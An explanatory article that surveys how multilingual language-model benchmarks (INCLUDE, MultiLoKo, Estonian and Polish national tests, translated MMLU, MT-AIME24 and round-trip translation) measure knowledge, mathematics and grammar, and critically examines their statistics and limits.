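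### What Anthropic and Google report

Developers publish test results on product pages and in system cards, which are longer documents about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a section on multilingual performance with two benchmarks, both of which test knowledge. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU across 42 languages, including English, and 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English and includes local cultural content. The card also lists SWE-bench Multilingual, but that benchmark covers programming languages.

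A model that averages 94.0% over languages as different as French, Igbo and Chichewa very likely understands most of them well, but the average can hide a weak language. If a model scored 80% in one language and averaged 94.3% in the other 41, its overall score would still be 94.0%. Good models also score too close together for the benchmark to distinguish them well. Claude Fable 5 scored 93.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 92.5%, and even Claude Sonnet 5 scored 89.0%.

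Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic warns that Claude's output quality varies by language. Neither multilingual benchmark can show where its writing is worse.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, which covers a family of downloadable models, lists one benchmark, MMMLU, under "Multilingual Q&A". The largest model scored 85.2% and the smallest 60.0%. Google DeepMind says the models support more than 140 languages, but MMMLU covers only 14. The score therefore provides no direct evidence, even of knowledge, for at least nine-tenths of the supported languages.

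Some product pages leave out multilingual tests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The main results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 14 benchmarks for coding, cybersecurity, robotics and other work, and none tests languages other than English.

The system card and the two product pages contain three multilingual benchmarks (Global-MMLU, MILU and MMMLU), none of which tests language competence. This small count covers only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it does not show what OpenAI or Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, now report. Developers also use tests not derived from MMLU, such as INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, the three that Uppadhyay and colleagues found most often.

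## Exams and quizzes written locally

Translations of MMLU keep its American bias, so researchers usually turn to native benchmarks, whose questions were first written in the language being tested, typically for local schools, licensing boards or quiz games. GreekMMLU covers one language, and other projects cover dozens.

### Exams from 52 countries

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) contains 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages. The exams come from schools and universities, from professional bodies such as those that license doctors, and from authorities that issue driving, fishing and boating licences. About 60% of the questions were newly collected, and the rest came from earlier collections, including ones in Arabic, Chinese, Persian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked the text of the new questions against the original documents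 and removed any questions that needed a picture or a table.

The researchers labelled whole exams, not single questions, by how much they depend on regional knowledge. By this rough measure, 34.4% of the questions need no regional knowledge, 18.8% concern local rules such as traffic law, and 16.4% concern local culture or history. The other 30.4% are in subjects such as business, which may differ between countries.

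Testing GPT-4o on the full collection cost more than $1,000, so most of the results come from a sample of 22,635 questions. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested in 2024, answered about 77% of them correctly. In Greek it scored about 71% overall but 54% on medical licensing questions. History exams allow a clearer comparison because the subject stays the same. GPT-4o did better on general history than on regional history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu.

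Romanou and colleagues also read 150 of GPT-4o's answers in six languages, including Greek. They attributed 38.6% of the errors to missing regional knowledge, 32% to hallucination, 26.7% to other factual mistakes and 2.7% to arithmetic. They chose subjects where the model did unusually badly, so these shares do not describe the whole benchmark, and some of the hallucinations may have started with a misread question. Still, most of the errors seem to come from not knowing the answer rather than from failing to understand the language.

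Some differences between languages came mostly from a limit on the length of replies, rather than from knowledge or grammar. In certain languages GPT-4o wrote a long explanation before its answer, and a limit of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut it off. When the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens, its accuracy rose by 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian, but only 3.1 on average.

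The 2026 edition, INCLUDE-2.0, has more than 220,000 questions from 86 countries, and 32 of its 91 languages are African. Romanou and colleagues separate its questions about well-documented regional facts, such as major historical events, from those about facts found mainly in local sources, such as the names of traditional instruments. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86.4% on the well-documented facts and 75.2% on the local ones. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped further, from 83.3% to 67.0%. GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these types, and its labels matched human ones in 76% of a sample, so the split is approximate.

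Gemini scored only 63.3% on the local facts when the same questions were in English. Two possible explanations have little to do with the model's grammar. A model may retrieve a local fact more easily in the language in which the fact appeared in its training data. GPT-5.5 also translated the questions without a full human check, and a badly translated name could make a question unanswerable.

On about 13.6% of the regional questions, 23 models taken together did no better than guessing in either language. The models probably lack the facts for these questions altogether. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of them.

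### New questions with short answers

Exams differ in subject and difficulty from country to country, so an Estonian score and a Telugu score on INCLUDE are hard to compare. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) used the same procedure to produce 500 new questions in each of 31 languages. The researchers took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated the topics from 1, for local ones such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden, to 5, for international ones such as YouTube, and the researchers dropped everything above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions with a single short answer. Two other people tried to answer each question, and the researchers discarded it if either thought the official answer was wrong or the wording was ambiguous.

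Answers must match the reference exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. This requires slightly more knowledge of the language than picking a letter does, because the model must spell a name correctly and in the right script. But the instructions limit answers to a name, a number or a place.

The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 34.4%, and its best language was almost 35 points ahead of its worst. All 11 models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. Exact matching also penalizes long-winded replies. This probably explains much of why Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7% in its base version but 2.5% in the version trained for chat, since chat training is very unlikely to have erased that much knowledge.

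Translators also put the English questions into the other 30 languages, so local and translated questions can be compared in the same format. In some languages, a model's scores on the two sets differed by as much as 22 points. A developer who relied on the translated questions could badly misjudge which languages need work, though the models ranked in the same order on both sets.

Every model's average score was between 2% and 34% lower with machine translation than with human translation. Sapenov and Savelka saw no such loss on PISA questions, possibly because their questions were multiple choice. The options could help a model understand a clumsily translated sentence, whereas a short-answer question has no options to help with a mistranslated name.

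### Language lessons among the exam subjects

*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) includes 800 questions from a board game. One asks where the Nargen Opera usually gives its concerts and offers four islands: *Naissaarel*, *Abrukal*, *Aegnal* and *Muhus*. Few people outside Estonia know that the answer is Naissaar. All four options already have the case endings that the sentence needs, including the different ending for Muhu, so a model only has to know the answer.

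Most questions in GreekMMLU, INCLUDE and MultiLoKo are like this. They change whose knowledge the test measures, but they still measure knowledge. There are exceptions, because schools also teach and examine language. GreekMMLU has 148 questions on grammar and spelling. INCLUDE has language exams, usually labelled "cultural", so any grammar questions under that label count towards the score for culture.

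*IndoMMLU*, a collection of Indonesian school exams, is a much bigger exception. According to *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (2023), which introduced it, 21% of the questions concern the Indonesian language and another 25% concern nine local languages and cultures.

These subject labels do not show how many of the questions test grammar. School lessons in a national language usually include reading and literature as well as grammar and spelling, and the second group combines languages with customs. The share of questions that test language competence is therefore probably well below 46%, but unlikely to be negligible. GPT-3.5 was the only model to pass at even the highest primary-school level, and no model showed familiarity with the local languages and cultures. A low score in the second group could come from ignorance of the languages or of the customs.

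Estonia's national exams are easier to interpret. Lillepalu and Alumäe collected 1,614 multiple-choice questions from exams held between 2003 and 2024, and 484 of them (30%) come from exams in Estonian as a second language. These are mainly gap-filling and reading comprehension questions, which test grammatical accuracy and understanding. The rest are about physics, chemistry, biology, geography, history and civics. A model's total score therefore partly reflects its competence in Estonian, although it chooses from given word forms instead of producing its own.

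The same researchers also tested whether models could produce the forms. In 1,400 items, they gave a model an adjective and a noun, such as *kollane päevalill* ("yellow sunflower"), and asked for the pair in a particular case, here *kollase päevalille* ("of a yellow sunflower").

| Model | National exams | Case forms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9% | 55.5% |
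| Qwen2-72B | 73.9% | 17.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, further trained for Estonian | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 54.2% | 9.9% |

The two versions of Llama are about 3 points apart on the exams but 71 points apart on case forms. Qwen2-72B beats the Estonian version of Llama by 16 points on the exams, yet gets fewer than one in five case forms right. Exam scores are therefore a poor guide for choosing a small model to write Estonian.

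Across all 26 models, though, Spearman's correlation between the two columns is about 0.86, partly because the models range so widely. The exam score gives a fair idea of which end of the list a model belongs to, but it poorly predicts how well a particular model inflects words.

Wu and colleagues left open whether a grammar test would agree with human voters better than exams do. In this Estonian study, it did not. Volunteers compared replies from 12 models to 57 open questions, and their preferences had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with exam scores but only 0.48 with scores for correcting grammatical errors. However, the correction score depends on how many characters differ between the model's sentence and a single reference answer, so a model loses marks for a good correction that differs from the reference. The low correlation may reflect this scoring method as much as the voters' indifference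 to grammar.

### When translated MMLU can replace a local test

Many languages have a translated MMLU but no large local exam collection. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) investigates when the translation is an adequate substitute for local exams. A test has what the paper calls proxy validity if its scores lead to the same conclusions as scores on another test. This differs from construct validity, because two tests could be perfect substitutes for each other even if neither measured grammar.

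The researchers tested 29 models, with 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, on both translated and locally written tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. DeepL produced the translations, which had about 2,800 questions per language. The local tests came from six sources but made seven pairs, because INCLUDE supplied both an Estonian and a Lithuanian set.

They first compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the share of model pairs that come out in the same order on both tests minus the share that come out in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. For Skolprov, a set of Swedish entrance and licensing exams, tau was 0.89, so about 19 in 20 pairs came out in the same order. For SwedishFacts, which has questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, or roughly three pairs in four.

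Such agreement may show only that good models do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tried to predict each model's local score in two ways:

local score = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × Belebele

local score = *a* + *b* × log(size) + *c* × Belebele + *d* × translated MMLU

Size is the number of parameters. Belebele is a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with the same passages and questions in 122 language versions. Here it measures how well a model understands the language. A regression finds the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that make the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. If the second formula predicts clearly better than the first, translated MMLU scores contain information about the local score that size and reading comprehension do not.

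In the table, "explained" means the share of the variation in local scores that a formula accounts for.

| Local test | Tau | Explained without MMLU | Explained with MMLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 0.89 | 85.6% | 98.4% | Robust |
| Estonian national exams | 0.88 | 95.4% | 97.9% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 89.0% | 96.5% | Robust |
| NRK quiz (Norwegian) | 0.85 | 93.4% | 97.5% | Robust |
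| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 95.1% | 96.0% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 81.8% | 87.7% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 35.3% | 38.8% | Null |

A result counts as robust if the improvement is statistically significant, the plausible range for *d* excludes zero, and the effect holds when any one of 17 model families is removed. The two marginal results are significant overall but fail at least one of the other conditions. The Danish result, for example, is not significant without the Llama models. The improvement for SwedishFacts was not significant (*p* = 0.242).

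The raw improvements are slightly misleading because the first formula sometimes leaves little variation to explain. It explains 95.1% of the variation in the Danish scores, so MMLU could add at most 4.9 percentage points. MMLU adds 0.9, or about 18% of what was left. By the same calculation, it explains about 89% of the remaining variation for Skolprov and 5% for SwedishFacts.

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its subjects overlap with those of the local test. Skolprov fits this well, since 465 of its 545 questions are about medicine and related professions, mathematics or physics, which MMLU also covers. Local content does not always weaken the match. The NRK result is robust even though about 86% of the NRK questions depend on Norwegian or other cultural knowledge, according to the researchers' automatic labels. The weaker result for the Estonian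 part of INCLUDE may be partly noise, because that part has only 224 questions.

Results on SwedishFacts are harder to explain because the test differs from MMLU in two ways. Nearly all its questions are about Sweden, and it is the only one of the local tests in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. A model might do badly because it lacks knowledge of the Swedish facts, or because it can pick out the right answer from a list but not produce it unaided. Separating these explanations would require multiple-choice questions about similar Swedish facts, or open questions with little local content.

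MultiLoKo's local and translated questions both require written answers, and models ranked similarly on the two sets. The question format may therefore explain part of the SwedishFacts result, although MultiLoKo tested only 11 models and used a different source of translated questions. The null result also doesn't prove that translated MMLU is useless for predicting SwedishFacts scores, because 29 models are few for a regression. When the researchers added English MMLU scores to both formulas, the plausible range for *d* lay just above zero, but the overall test was still not significant (*p* = 0.092).

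Most questions in the seven local tests are about facts or school subjects, but two also contain language questions. The Estonian exams include 484 second-language questions, and Skolprov includes 80 questions from an aptitude test with sections on vocabulary and reading. The regressions use only total scores, so they do not show whether translated MMLU predicts how well models answer those questions. Belebele does not settle this either, because it tests reading. The 29 models did not include the Estonian version of Llama, whose exam score was a poor guide to how well it inflects words.

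## Round-trip translation as a check on knowledge and mathematics tests

If a multilingual exam ranks models in the same order as an English test of the same subject, the language of the exam may matter very little. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) made this comparison and concluded that leading multilingual benchmarks measure mathematics and recall of facts.

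Skorobogat and colleagues argue that scores on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics test, and INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions, closely follow scores on English tests of the same skills but not the ratings that users give the models. They add that the models' failures are mostly mistakes of logic or fact, and that the models reason mostly in English, whatever the language of the question. As an alternative, the researchers propose having a model translate an English text into other languages and back, then checking whether the meaning has changed.

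### Mathematics problems in other languages

The best-known translated mathematics test, MGSM, consists of 250 English school problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Recent models solve more than 90% of them, so Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built harder tests in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*. One, MT-AIME24, contains the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, in 55 languages, with translations by GPT-4o. Every answer is a number, and each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points of the score in a language. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.3% on MGSM but averaged 45.3% on MT-AIME24.

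A gap between languages on such a test can come from the test itself. GPT-5 scored 97.6% on MGSM in English and 80.0% in French, although there is plenty of French training text. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced this partly to a scoring program that misread French numbers, in which 2.000 means two thousand. The translators had also made mistakes, such as a German problem that asks how many girls are in the scouts when the English asks how many are not.

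After the researchers corrected the questions and the scoring, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then each had at most a 2-point gap between their highest and lowest scores across the eleven languages. Smaller models still had trouble with some languages. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

### Comparing the rankings

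Skorobogat and colleagues compared the models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B. Each comes in a "thinking" version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a version that answers more directly, so the researchers had six entries to rank. They chose models of similar strength so that differences in size would not produce the correlations.

The user ratings came from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The site converts users' votes into ratings with the Elo system, which was borrowed from chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of comparisons between them.

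| Scores compared | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 and AIME25, an English mathematics test | 0.94 |
| INCLUDE and MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test | 0.83 |
| MT-AIME24 and user ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE and user ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation and user ratings | 0.94 |

The thinking versions scored much higher than their non-thinking counterparts on INCLUDE and on MT-AIME24, where the gap was more than 20 percentage points, but users often rated them no higher.

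Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since MGSM scores agreed well with users' votes. But their models varied widely in size, and larger models tend to be better at both mathematics and whatever users want. The six entries here differ mainly in whether they think before answering, which helps a great deal with competition mathematics but perhaps not much with tasks like writing an email.

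### What six entries can show

For six entries, the formula for Spearman's correlation simplifies to

ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 35.

If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbours, each of those two is off by one, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. The next lower possible value of ρ is 0.89.

Six entries can be ranked in 6! = 720 orders. One order matches a given ranking exactly and five differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so six of the 720 give a correlation of 0.94 or more. If the order were random, the chance of such close agreement would be 6/720, or 0.008, which is the *p*-value that Skorobogat and colleagues report. For a correlation of 0.83 or more, the count is 21 orders and the chance is 0.029.

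The weak correlations cannot be distinguished from zero. Of the 720 orders, 331 (46%) give −0.09 or lower, and 237 (33%) give −0.26 or lower. The correlations also don't rule out a fairly strong positive relationship. For MT-AIME24, the usual approximation, which is crude for so few entries, gives a 95% interval of about −0.84 to 0.78. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small number of entries and say the correlations are meant to show a contrast in direction, not to serve as tests on their own.

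Counting all 720 orders also treats the six entries as unrelated, although they are two versions each of three models. If the two versions of each model always ranked next to each other, only 48 orders would be possible. Four of those would give 0.94 or more, so the chance of a value that high would rise from under 1% to about 8%. This matters most for round-trip translation, where the two versions of each model scored close together.

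The pairs create a different problem for the mathematics tests, because much of the 0.94 correlation could come from the single fact that thinking first helps with hard mathematics in any language. If the three thinking versions took the top three places on both MT-AIME24 and AIME25, the correlation would average 0.77 even with a random order inside each group of three. The correlation still supports the claim that MT-AIME24 mostly measures mathematics, but the six models' results are closer to one independent observation than to six.

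### The errors and the language of reasoning

Reading the wrong answers gives more direct evidence. Skorobogat and colleagues classified by hand every error the thinking version of Qwen3-235B made in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a failure of reasoning. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge. In four other models, misunderstood questions rarely accounted for more than 25% of the errors in a language on MT-AIME24, or more than 10% on INCLUDE. Romanou and colleagues had found much the same when they read GPT-4o's wrong answers.

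The MT-AIME24 percentages may rest on very few cases, however, because a model that solves 24 of the 30 problems in a language makes only six errors. Where misunderstandings reach a quarter of the errors, they are not negligible.

Most of the models also reasoned almost entirely in English, so Skorobogat and colleagues infer that the failures of logic and knowledge happened in English rather than in the other language. This inference does not hold for all their data. On INCLUDE, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, whose errors they had classified in most detail, always reasoned in the language of the question. Another model, MiMo-V2-Flash, did so between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the language.

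Even a model that reasons in English has to understand the question, and it may have to reply in the question's language. When given mathematics problems in Swahili, Qwen3-32B replied in Swahili only about half the time. A program that checks only for the right number would not detect this, although a Swahili speaker would notice it at once.

### Smaller models and low-resource languages

All six entries are large models, and the ratings cover seven languages with plenty of training text: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Misread questions are much more common among weaker models and in other languages.

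Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* by helping models understand the questions. They started the model's reasoning on PolyMath, another translated mathematics test, with a correct English translation of the question. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the easiest problems.

| Language of the question | Without the translation | With the translation |
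|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% |

So the model could do most of the mathematics but often could not understand the problem in Swahili. On science questions from a short edition of MMLU-ProX, the translation raised its Swahili score from 53.6% to 73.5%. The larger GPT-OSS-20B had less room to improve, and its average score on the easy problems, relative to its score in its best language, rose only from 91% to 94%.

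Kang and colleagues also compared how well five models translated each language into English with how well they did mathematics in it, relative to their best language. Across ten languages the correlation was 0.951. Skorobogat and colleagues compared different models, whereas Kang and colleagues compared each model's results across languages, so the two findings are compatible. A model's score on a mathematics test in Swahili depends heavily on its mathematical ability, but the gap between its Swahili and English scores depends much more on how well it reads Swahili, if the translations are sound.

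That gap still reflects reading rather than writing. When Kang and colleagues took the answer from Qwen3-4B's reasoning instead of its final reply, the Swahili score rose only from 29.3% to 31.7%. The model therefore lost little in writing its reply, although the reply only had to contain a number.

Son and colleagues found another large difference between languages in a small model they had trained. Letting it reason for longer raised its score on the competition problems by 20 points in English, or six problems out of 30, but by an average of only 1.94 points in the other languages, or just over half a problem. They did not separate misreading from poor reasoning, and they warn that much larger models may behave differently.

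Correct answers can also come with poor reasoning or explanations. *Beg to Differ* (2025) examined reasoning on Global-MMLU in five languages. Accuracy fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, while the agreement between the models' reasoning and their answers worsened disproportionately. For *PluraMath* (2026), people read a small sample of models' solutions to mathematics problems. In under-represented languages, the explanations were less coherent, and most models often switched to English. Accuracy therefore overstates how well the models would serve speakers of these languages who want a solution explained.

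### What users vote for

Skorobogat and colleagues treat LMArena as the standard that a multilingual test should match. Its users read what the models write in their languages, whereas an exam can be scored without anyone reading the answers. But the users vote on the whole reply, and grammar is only one consideration, perhaps a minor one, judging by Lillepalu and Alumäe's Estonian volunteers.

All six entries probably write French and Japanese well enough that grammar seldom decides a vote. Ratings in Amharic or Quechua might depend more on an entry's command of the language, but neither is among the seven languages.

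Another, simpler reason MT-AIME24 scores might not match users' ratings is that few users ask for competition mathematics. Comparing AIME25 scores with the ratings for English replies would test this. If those did not match either, the mismatch would have nothing to do with other languages. They probably would not match, because AIME25 and MT-AIME24 rank the six entries in almost the same order.

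Even if a larger study confirmed the low correlations with user ratings, they would show only that these tests predict satisfaction poorly, not which test measures language better. The evidence that MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE mainly measure mathematics and knowledge comes from the errors and from the English tests.

### The Lost in Translation benchmark

The alternative, a benchmark named Lost in Translation (LiT), has 200 English texts. A model translates each text through eight different sequences of four languages, returning to English at the end of each sequence, for 1,600 items in all. Academic abstracts make up 20% of the texts, and another 20% are informal, with slang and idioms. The other 60% depend on things like implication, politeness or the links between sentences.

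Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, compares the original English text with the version translated back into English. It marks each error as minor, major or critical and deducts 1, 5 or 25 points from a starting score of 100. A text passes with 80 or more, so a single critical error fails it, while a text with three major and five minor errors still passes. The judging doesn't require Greek or Hausa, and nobody has to write reference translations, so adding texts takes little work.

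The percentages below are the share of texts that passed.

| Languages, in order | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0% | 90.5% | 85.0% |
| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 98.0% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% |
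| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5% | 90.0% | 46.5% |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5% | 60.0% | 1.5% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash ranked first among the 22 entries tested, but it still failed to preserve more than half the texts in round-trip translation through Quechua and Guarani. Other ways of scoring the same translations, including a simple 0-to-100 score, gave nearly the same ranking.

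The long sequences exaggerate the weakness of any single translation, though. Each text goes through five translations, including the final one into English. If a model preserved 90% of texts each time, 59% would survive all five, which is about Gemini's average on the last two sequences. Poor translation in one language is also enough to ruin a sequence. Gemma presumably did not fail on Portuguese or Spanish, but it is unclear from its 4.0% score whether Quechua or Guarani caused more of the failures. Skorobogat and colleagues recommend testing the languages separately in future.

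The correlation of 0.94 with user ratings comes from shorter round trips, in which the models translated the texts into one of the seven LMArena languages and straight back, rather than from these sequences. On the full benchmark, the thinking version of Kimi K2 leads the non-thinking version by 11.6 points and that of Qwen3-235B leads by 10.3, while DeepSeek's two versions are about level. Skorobogat and colleagues object to this kind of large advantage for thinking versions in MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE. The full benchmark may therefore agree with user ratings less well than the shorter round trips do.

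They also cite the 0.94 correlation as evidence that the automated judge is reliable. A single correlation over six related entries is weak evidence for both the method and the judge.

### Good English from a bad translation

The old objection to round-trip translation is that the final text can be good even when the intermediate translation is bad. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives the example of "tit for tat", which the online translator Babelfish turned into *melharuco para o tat*, a meaningless phrase in Portuguese, and then back into "tit for tat". Errors in the final text may also come entirely from the translation back into the original language.

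Somers also tested the method on four texts and five free translation programs. He scored both the outward translations and the round trips with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference text. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04. A different measure of overlap gave 0.61, which he still considered too low to be useful. When a program could not analyse a sentence, it translated word for word and recovered many of the original words on the way back. Somers cautioned that both measures reward matching words even if the sentence makes no sense, and he wanted to repeat the work with human raters.

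Modern systems do not work this way. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, report that round trips allow accurate automatic evaluation of neural translation. Skorobogat and colleagues also tested models on 60 sentences chosen to be difficult for the method, including sentences with idioms, words with several meanings, or a structure that becomes clear only at the end. Models ranked almost the same on these as on the main benchmark (correlation 0.95). After reading some of the translations, the researchers concluded that stronger models often keep an awkward phrase through the round trip instead of repairing it, because they follow the instruction to translate faithfully.

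This is only a partial answer, because the 60 sentences went through the same round trips and the judge again saw only English. Any error that disappears on the way back would disappear from both tests, so agreement between them cannot show that the intermediate texts were good. The models were also told to use natural, idiomatic language and not to translate word for word, so a model that followed this instruction might well smooth out an awkward phrase. Speakers of the intermediate languages would have to rate those texts to settle the question.

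### Mistakes that disappear in English

Some grammatical errors change the meaning, and round-trip translation can catch them. Ο σκύλος δάγκωσε τον άντρα means "the dog bit the man", while Τον σκύλο δάγκωσε ο άντρας means "the man bit the dog". The words come in the same order, and only the case forms show who bit whom. A model that confused these forms would probably return a sentence with a different meaning from the original.

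Many other errors don't show up in the English translation. If a model wrote της παύσους instead of της παύσης, it would very likely still translate the phrase back as "of the cessation". If it used the singular verb κοιμάται in the sentence about the dogs in the room, the English would probably still be "are sleeping". A model could even leave out every accent in a Greek text without the English showing it, because the context usually makes the meaning clear. Strong models tend to preserve awkward phrases, so a clumsy idiom can stay clumsy in English, but they can't preserve a noun ending from the wrong class because English has no equivalent.

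Formality can also be lost, since English uses "you" in both formal and informal speech. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that unsuitable formality and awkward wording in the intermediate translation may not show up in the final English text. Their judge is told to look for grammar and spelling errors, but it sees only English text.

LiT requires a model to write whole paragraphs in other languages, which MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE do not. It can show whether the meaning survives translation, but it doesn't directly test whether the paragraphs are grammatically correct. *M-GATE*, which includes both round trips and a test of grammatical errors, found only a moderate correlation between the two across models.

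## Polish, Korean and Luxembourgish tests of the language itself

Round-trip translation misses a wrong noun ending because English has no equivalent. A few national benchmarks test the language more directly, by asking the model questions about grammar, vocabulary, spelling and pronunciation. They come closer to measuring language competence than history or law exams do, although most of them test what a model knows about a language more than how well it uses it.

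### The grammar questions in PLCC

PLCC, the Polish test of language and culture, has 600 questions, 100 in each of six categories (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models*). Four categories cover Poland's history, geography, culture and tradition, and art and entertainment. The other two are grammar and vocabulary. The grammar questions cover spelling, morphology, phonetics, word formation, parts of speech and rhetorical figures. The vocabulary questions are mostly about rarer words, idioms and proverbs, with some slang and dialect. A third of the PLCC score depends on questions about the Polish language, a far larger share than questions about the Greek language have in GreekMMLU.

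About half the questions offer options or lists to choose from. The rest usually need a one-sentence answer containing a particular fact. A program removes punctuation from each answer and reduces every word to its base form, since a correct Polish answer may contain any of a noun's case forms. It then checks for the required words and gives one point or none.

This makes the marking fair to correct answers but lenient towards bad grammar. "I don't have a book" is *Nie mam książki* in Polish, with "book" in the genitive because the verb is negated. *Nie mam książkę* wrongly uses the accusative. *Książki* and *książkę* share the base form *książka*, so the program would treat the two sentences as identical. The question writers can switch this step off when a question asks for a specific form, but a model that answers a history question in ungrammatical Polish normally loses no marks.

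Dadas and colleagues give an example of errors the program would miss. They asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, how to protect oneself from colds and flu. It used wrong word forms, invented *wakcynacja* from the English "vaccination" (the Polish word is *szczepienie*), recommended vaccination against *grzebień* ("comb"), and finished in English. On PLCC the same model scored 29% for grammar, its best category, and 5% for art and entertainment. Several other small models also did better on grammar than on most of the cultural questions, perhaps because they could guess more of the grammar answers.

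Grammar was usually a weak point for the strongest models of late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 both scored lowest in grammar, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Scores have risen a good deal since. The website Codesota has a copy of the PLCC leaderboard with 165 entries, and its *PLCC* page matches the paper's figures for several older models. The 2026 scores below come from Codesota's pages *Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview*, *GPT-5.2-2025-12-11 (high reasoning)*, *GPT-5.2-2025-12-11 (medium reasoning)* and *GPT-5.4-2026-03-05 (no reasoning)*. The last column is the average of the four categories about Poland, calculated from the published scores.

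| Model | Grammar | Vocabulary | History, geography, culture and art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 96% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 87% | 86% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning effort | 82% | 86% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 79% | 85% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 79% | 77% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 67% | 80% | 85.3% |
| Bielik-2.3 (2024) | 49% | 61% | 65.8% |

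Grammar is still the lowest of Gemini 3.1 Pro's six scores, but the gap is now small. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scores about the same as GPT-4o on knowledge of Poland, but it answers 12 more of the 100 grammar questions correctly. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered five more grammar questions correctly but no more in vocabulary or history. That would make sense if a model can work out the answer to a grammar question step by step but has to recall a date. Five questions is a small gain, though, since a score near 80% on a category's 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

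The Polish group SpeakLeash built the Bielik models by further training models from the French company Mistral on Polish text. An early version, Bielik-0.1, scored 46.7% on the whole test, compared with 21.8% for Mistral 7B, but only 29% on grammar, compared with 27%. The extra training very probably improved the model's written Polish and clearly taught it a lot about Polish culture, but hardly helped it answer questions about grammar.

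Across the paper's 28 models, the Spearman correlation between the grammar score and the average of the four cultural categories is about 0.93, so ranking the models by grammar gives much the same order as ranking them by knowledge of Poland. The two Bielik models fit this pattern worst, each ranking about seven places lower on grammar than on culture.

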